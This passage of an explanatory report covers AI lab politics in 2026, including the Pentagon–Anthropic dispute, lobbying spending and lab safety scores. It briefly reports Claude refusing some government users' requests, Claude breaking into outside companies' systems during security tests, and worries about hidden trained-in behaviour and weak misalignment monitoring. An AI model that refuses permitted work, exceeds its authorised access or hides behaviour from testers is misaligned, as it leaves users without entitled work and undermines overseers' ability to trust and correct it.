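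According to 华尔街见闻's account of the post, Amodei also argued that officials who can block any model without justifying themselves to a court may end up being lenient, and that regulators who have to go through the courts often apply tougher standards. This may be true over many cases, because an agency has to investigate properly to build a record. Court review would help less in an emergency, when a lab might release a model before the agency had finished its case.

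Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary decisions by officials, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Protection from political retaliation is a legitimate aim and need not reduce safety. Congress could let the government stop a model for, say, 14 days without a court order, and then require it to convince a judge that the model should stay stopped.

### Amodei's five principles

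Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Stanton explains each of them:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
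- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The principles fix several of the faults that critics had found in the draft, as the table shows.

| | Public framework, June | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
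|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models? | Independent evaluators, under a system that rates and assigns them | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations that they license |
| Who can block a model? | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them only if federal rules are at least as strict | Congress overrides most rules on frontier AI safety | Not covered |

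The November version would let the government stop training and internal use as well as releases. But the last principle is still only an aim, and Amodei calls the plan an early outline. The hardest question for such a law is how to measure the pace of progress, on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree.

He would combine these rules with tighter controls on China's access to chips, data centres and American models. This answers the objection that American labs would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. The controls would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, so the company loses nothing by supporting them.

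The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and their Senate leaders promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a federal law would need many Republican votes. Until one passes, state laws are likely to matter more. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for bills stronger than SB 53, and that it played a key part in passing Illinois' law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

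### Who paid for the campaigns

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Some nonprofits also spend on politics without naming their donors, and critics call this spending dark money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from the AI industry to both kinds of group before the 2026 elections.

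That total includes gifts from companies and from their executives and investors, so it does not show how much any one lab gave. The table lists some of the known donors to the two main networks separately, using figures from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| Donor | Type | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
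| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Executive and spouse | Leading the Future | Among its largest donors |
| Dario Amodei | Executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Company | A nonprofit linked to Public First | At least $20 million, not for use in elections |

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

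Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of elections, but the gift may still have freed the nonprofit's other money for them. Suppose a group has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a donor gives it $10 million for education only, it can spend all of its original $20 million on elections. Whether this happened depends on how the nonprofit and its other donors reacted.

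Brockman donates personally, not on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act, while Leading the Future, with Brockman's money, campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law. Politicians guessing at what OpenAI wants may give more weight to the millions its president has donated than to the company's public statements.

### What the money achieved

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing Bores in one Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, according to Sledge. Stan puts the spending on that race slightly higher, at about $15 million by Public First for Bores and more than $8.1 million by Leading the Future against him.

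Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped to keep a prominent supporter of regulation out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Other legislators may have learned from the race that sponsoring an AI law can bring millions of dollars of attacks, and that lesson could matter more to Leading the Future than the seat.

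The networks became much more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked new data centres and AI systems nobody had asked for.

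The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a tally by Fortune that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans backed by both networks lost, in a year when their party lost both chambers, so the results do not clearly show what voters thought of AI policy.

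Neither network's success rate would be a good measure of its influence. If a super PAC supports 18 candidates in safe seats and two in close races, and loses both close races, it can still say that 90% of its candidates won, even though it probably didn't change any results. Lobbyists still have a reason to spend money in safe seats, because it may earn them the gratitude of the members of Congress who win there.

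AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters were already turning against the industry, so both networks might have achieved more by spending less conspicuously.

### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. A few companies each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they invest heavily in getting it. The rule's cost is spread over millions of people, none of whom loses enough to make fighting it worthwhile.

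*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems legislators think about, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, industry influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Officials' deference to people of high status and industry influence over the media each came up in seven.

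The interviews show which dangers worry experts, but not how often capture happens. Still, labs were using several of these channels in 2026. Anthropic gave legislators a ready-made draft. Labs also hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and they limit what evaluators can publish. Amodei expects governments to listen to him partly because he runs a leading lab, so his theory of change relies on the deference that worried the experts.

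Strict rules can also serve an industry if they hurt small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of $50 billion. Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be less than 2% of revenue. Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes.

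That exemption does not address the criticism that Amodei wants to suppress open models, which anyone can download and change. If a law required filters that users could not remove, no developer of open models could comply, however rich it was, and labs that keep their models private would gain. But a terrorist could delete the filters on an open model, so such a law could serve both Anthropic's interests and the public's.

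Amodei dismissed talk of capture in AI regulation as mostly meaningless. Thomas Massie, a Republican member of the House, later replied to Amodei's December post by describing regulatory capture in six steps. In his account, chief executives write laws to regulate themselves, they fund politicians through political committees, and those politicians pass the laws. Regulators then gain broad discretion, the industry influences how they use it, and consumers suffer. Massie thought AI had reached about the third step.

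Massie's list fits the drafting and the donations well, but Anthropic's leaked bill only partly matches it. The bill gave regulators very little discretion, which is why safety advocates disliked it. Capture would have been more likely to happen through the bill's self-certified evaluators, because labs could have given more business to lenient ones.

Campaign Legal Center objects to the spending on both sides. It argues that when a few companies and rich individuals dominate the debate about their own industry, they drown out everyone else. On this view, Public First's money is part of the problem even if its policies are good. Public First's supporters could answer that letting Leading the Future spend unopposed would not give the public more say.

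### Whether legislators need the labs' help

Labs know how models behave during training, which safeguards fail and how much a test costs. Legislators need this information, and some of it exists nowhere else. A legislature that refused to talk to labs would write worse laws. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry has an important role in making policy.

Legislators can use the labs' knowledge without letting the labs write the law. They can require companies to hand over evidence, question employees who have no say in lobbying decisions, and ask evaluators to check the answers. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. These measures would cost far less than the labs spend on a single model.

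After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics to report on frontier AI, and their recommendations influenced SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, later joined Anthropic's trust and then the company itself. His career reflects how small the pool of experts is, and nothing suggests that he favoured Anthropic in the report.

Labs contribute political support as well as expertise. According to Amodei, SB 1047 needed a large company's consent for political reasons, whatever its technical merits. If he was right, safety advocates had to choose between a bill that a lab had helped to weaken and probably no bill. SB 1047 did not become law, but SB 53 passed a year later with Anthropic's endorsement.

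### How to tell sincere advocacy from self-serving advocacy

Sincere and selfish labs would take many of the same actions, so those actions are weak evidence of a lab's motives. Support for rules that would be expensive for the lab is much better evidence, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. A sincere lab would endorse a mild law like SB 53 with a probability of 90%, and a selfish lab that already complies with it would do so with a probability of 60%. An endorsement would then raise the chance that the lab is sincere from 50% to only 0.45/0.75, or 60%. If the law would cost the lab billions of dollars, the two probabilities might be 60% and 10%, and an endorsement would raise the chance to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

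Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow a lab down by keeping it from using its best model for research. But it would also slow competitors, which could help the leading company stay ahead. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity by supporting a version that applied only to the most capable models, since rivals could then catch up while it waited.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. An accuser has to define the public interest, show that a policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and had enough influence to cause it. The leaked bill meets part of that standard, because it was weaker than a bill already before Congress and would have protected Anthropic from the government. But Anthropic promised to revise it and Congress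 did not pass it, so no policy changed.

Consistency over time would help too. A lab has probably let its interests affect its judgement if it supports licensing when it is small but opposes it once billions of dollars are at stake, or if it starts supporting regulation when it takes the lead. Anthropic's public positions have been fairly steady, which is why the gap between its June framework and its October draft attracted so much attention.

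Outsiders could make that comparison only because someone leaked the draft. American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed and how much it spent, but not what it asked for. If companies had to publish any legislative text they gave to congressional offices, voters could check each lab's private requests against its public promises.

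## Governments as customers, testers and gatekeepers

A government can influence a lab without passing a law. It can buy the lab's models, test them, and use powers it already has to keep them off the market. The United States government did all three in 2026. Its dispute with Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed.

### Why labs work with governments

A lab that deals with officials regularly can warn them early about a dangerous model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos, a model it first deployed for cybersecurity work. A lab that supplies the armed forces can also tell them what its models cannot do reliably. The agencies can help the lab in return. Intelligence services know more than any company about how foreign spies steal technology, and government scientists can use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to test what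 a model reveals.

These ties make it harder for a lab to enforce its own rules. A lab's usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with a model. The lab can monitor ordinary customers and cut them off, but on the Pentagon's systems Anthropic can't see what users ask Claude and can't shut the model down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's only protection is the contract, and a government that dislikes the contract can buy elsewhere or punish the supplier.

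The punishment can cost a lab far more than the lost contract. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. But many of its other customers also work for the military, and Anthropic feared that losing its federal and defence business would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic clearance for top secret work after vetting the company for 18 months.

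In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of people, but such records are of limited use without AI to turn them into a profile of each person.

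On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

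Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

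Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within three weeks. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

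### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The appeals court ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The table compares the two decisions.

| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
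| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | A wider group, including suppliers with no ill intent |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

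According to 华尔街见闻, the judges in Washington did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the 2018 law does not require bad motives. The two results are therefore compatible. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems. The courts' accounts of why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile.

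CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.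 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government backed away from this claim in San Francisco, because Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. But government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version of Claude, before delivering it, to follow the company's moral and political judgements, whatever the contract allowed.

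That worry is technically reasonable, because the Pentagon tests each model before using it but tests can miss hidden behaviour. However, the same applies to every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. Its lawyers said the difference was that the government could no longer trust Anthropic.

The appeals court pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Michael also said that, in a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits, though no commander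 would want to wait for a company's answer during an attack.

The evidence in San Francisco makes the record look less alarming. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

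The government also argues on democratic grounds that a company should not decide how the country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

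But the Pentagon could have solved that problem without a supply-chain designation by no longer buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but objected to the additional penalties, which she found had more to do with making an example of Anthropic than with protecting military systems.

### What other labs accepted

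OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement reflected the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that OpenAI would build technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, despite employee protests. Elon Musk's xAI has not publicly objected to the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so all three companies presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

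A contract that allows every lawful use gives no protection if the law is too weak. If Congress permitted a new form of surveillance, Anthropic's clause would still forbid it, while a supplier that had promised only to follow the law would have to allow it. Technical safeguards could be stronger than either contract, because a model might refuse a request that nobody at the lab would see. But the appeals court was worried about this kind of refusal. If OpenAI's safeguards work as Altman described, the Pentagon may have accepted a greater risk of interruption from OpenAI than Anthropic's two clauses would have created.

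### Testing before release

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, often before release. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. They advise the lab and the government, but can't block a release themselves. In May 2026 the American centre announced voluntary agreements with several leading labs for early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY.

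On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that this was a reversal. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. The White House had shelved an earlier draft of the new order because officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation. Goryachev writes that officials had settled the details by early August, and that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would submit models up to 30 days before release.

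The government also had a way to compel a lab. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls are meant to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, but a company that sells worldwide over the internet cannot easily serve only Americans, so the controls can take a model off the market altogether. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, which describes both cases, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order states that it does not require a licence.

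A lab may legally refuse a voluntary review, but officials might then keep its model off the market. For a new model that would earn $50 million a day, waiting 30 days for the review would cost the lab $1.5 billion. If refusing carried a 50% chance of a 90-day delay, the expected loss would be $2.25 billion, so the lab would do better to accept the review.

This system can work quickly because officials can stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, as some critics of Anthropic's leaked bill wanted. But a lab needs to know what standard its model has to meet, and the public needs a way to tell a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic was already suing the government when the Commerce Department acted, so outsiders could not easily rule out a political motive.

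### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Amodei joined Trump and other technology executives at the White House. The others included Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI in general, not just for systems far more capable than people.

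Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier AI, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. Amodei says the Accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, which only some of the labs had promised before.

Several checks can catch more mistakes than one if they fail independently. If each of four such checks missed a dangerous fault 30% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But checks inside one company often fail together, because the same managers choose the staff and control the information. Board supervision is also weak at Meta and SpaceX, whose founders can replace the directors.

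The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditors would break its promise without breaking the law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

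### Whether speaking out costs a lab influence

Anthropic warns investors in its share filing that its positions on safety may bring political backlash. The company had already told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

The two courts' accounts have different implications for other labs. Lin found no sign that officials distrusted Anthropic until the dispute became public, which suggests that a lab could refuse a demand quietly and lose only the contract. In the appeals court's view, Anthropic got into trouble by refusing the clause, so keeping quiet would not have helped. Either way, other labs have seen what can happen to a lab that refuses. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers openly.

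Anthropic kept some influence, however. In April, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, its leaders had what the company called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. According to Wallstreetcn, the commerce secretary said in early September that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, although the Pentagon kept its designation of the company. Amodei was then invited to help launch the Accord. Officials probably kept talking to Anthropic because they needed its models. That supports Amodei's view that governments listen to a leading lab, but they might have excluded a weaker lab with the same principles.

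Anthropic lost the most influence over military use, the subject of the dispute. The Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" rule and had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit how the armed forces use AI. But the refusal showed that the company would keep a limit even when doing so was very expensive. If the full appeals court sides with Anthropic, other labs will have less to fear if they also refuse.

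## Whether structure predicts conduct

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite serious consequences for the company, but one dispute cannot show whether its legal structure contributed to that decision. If protective structures work, labs that have them should generally behave more safely than labs without them. Outsiders have scored the labs' conduct several times, so a rough comparison is possible.

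### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far all sixteen had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

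The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because companies that make neither got full marks.

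OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs with the most unusual structures, took the first two places. But OpenAI beat Google by only two points out of 30, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven points per company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Within the forum, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82% and the four ordinary corporations 71%. The gap between members and non-members was therefore about three times the gap between legal forms within the forum. Inflection, a smaller lab founded as a public benefit corporation, scored only 37%, although Microsoft had hired most of its staff by then.

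Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed what any company did. The White House had not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them, and a company could score well for things it would have done anyway.

### Promises made in Seoul

The pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because each of them had to publish a safety framework. In February 2025, by which time twenty companies had signed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had published no framework, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. METR's index now lists six without one, presumably because others have published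 since.

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%.

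Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for risk. These scores measure what companies promise, and a company with a high score could still break its promises.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies.

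Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the racing models described earlier. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
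|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One panellist called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

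Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. Changes in the method may explain some of this. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and panellists criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, so the panel had less evidence in the company's favour.

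The panel's most serious complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. A trust had some control over Anthropic, a nonprofit over OpenAI, a parent company over Google DeepMind and a founder with most of the votes over Meta, but none of them kept the lab's promise intact.

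### What the labs and others object to

The labs have said little in public about their grades. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind objected that such assessments did not cover all of its safety work. Four of the nine companies did not answer the 2026 survey.

The panel criticised Anthropic's military work, partly because of a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits, because a person had made the final decision.

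Chinese companies have a stronger objection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it graded companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulates advanced AI directly, so its companies have less need for policies of their own.

The institute also has its own views to promote. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A lab could lose marks on both even if it ran excellent safety tests.

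### How disclosure raises a score

Companies that publish more tend to score better, both in the Index and in the White House study. Two labs with identical safety practices could each earn a C, or 2.0, in five areas of the Index and still get different overall scores. If one publishes a lot and gets a B+ for information sharing, it scores 2.22 overall, while the other, which publishes little and gets a D, scores 1.83. That 0.38 difference is as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Secrecy would probably lower the second lab's other grades too, since the panel could not credit work it did not know about.

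It makes sense to reward openness, because outsiders can correct a problem only if they hear about it. But some of the worst risks leave little public evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Two disclosures that Anthropic made after the Index closed to new evidence show what such a comparison can miss. In August the company revealed that the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons had not run on a large set of its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap affected two editions of the Index in which Anthropic came first.

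The other disclosure concerned security tests in which Claude broke into outside companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It didn't find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

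If outsiders only count reported incidents, a lab that searches hard for them will look worse than one that never checks. For example, a lab that had ten incidents and caught 80% of them would report eight, while a lab that had thirty and caught 10% would report three.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An evaluator who reads internal documents can avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely for several separate reasons. The models are probably not very good at acting covertly, serious unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misaligned models might attempt. Anthropic still raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low".

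In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

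The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Most people outside Anthropic could read only the public report, so they would have trusted the monitoring too much if they relied on it.

The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. A lab that is safe because it monitors its models well may stay safe when it builds a stronger one, but a lab that is safe because its models are still too weak to do much damage becomes less safe with each stronger model.

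METR has questioned Anthropic's reasoning on automated research too. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR far more data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR's evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

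These criticisms do not show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, because no other lab has let METR publish reviews like these. However, the four labs that joined METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all agreed to some outside scrutiny.

### The scores beside legal form

The Index is not a fair test of whether legal structure improves conduct, because the panel grades structure as part of governance. The last column of the table therefore leaves out governance and averages the letter grades for the other five areas. These averages are slightly low for every lab because the institute rounds its grades down.

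| Lab | Who has the final say | White House commitments | First safety framework | Safety Index | Index without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
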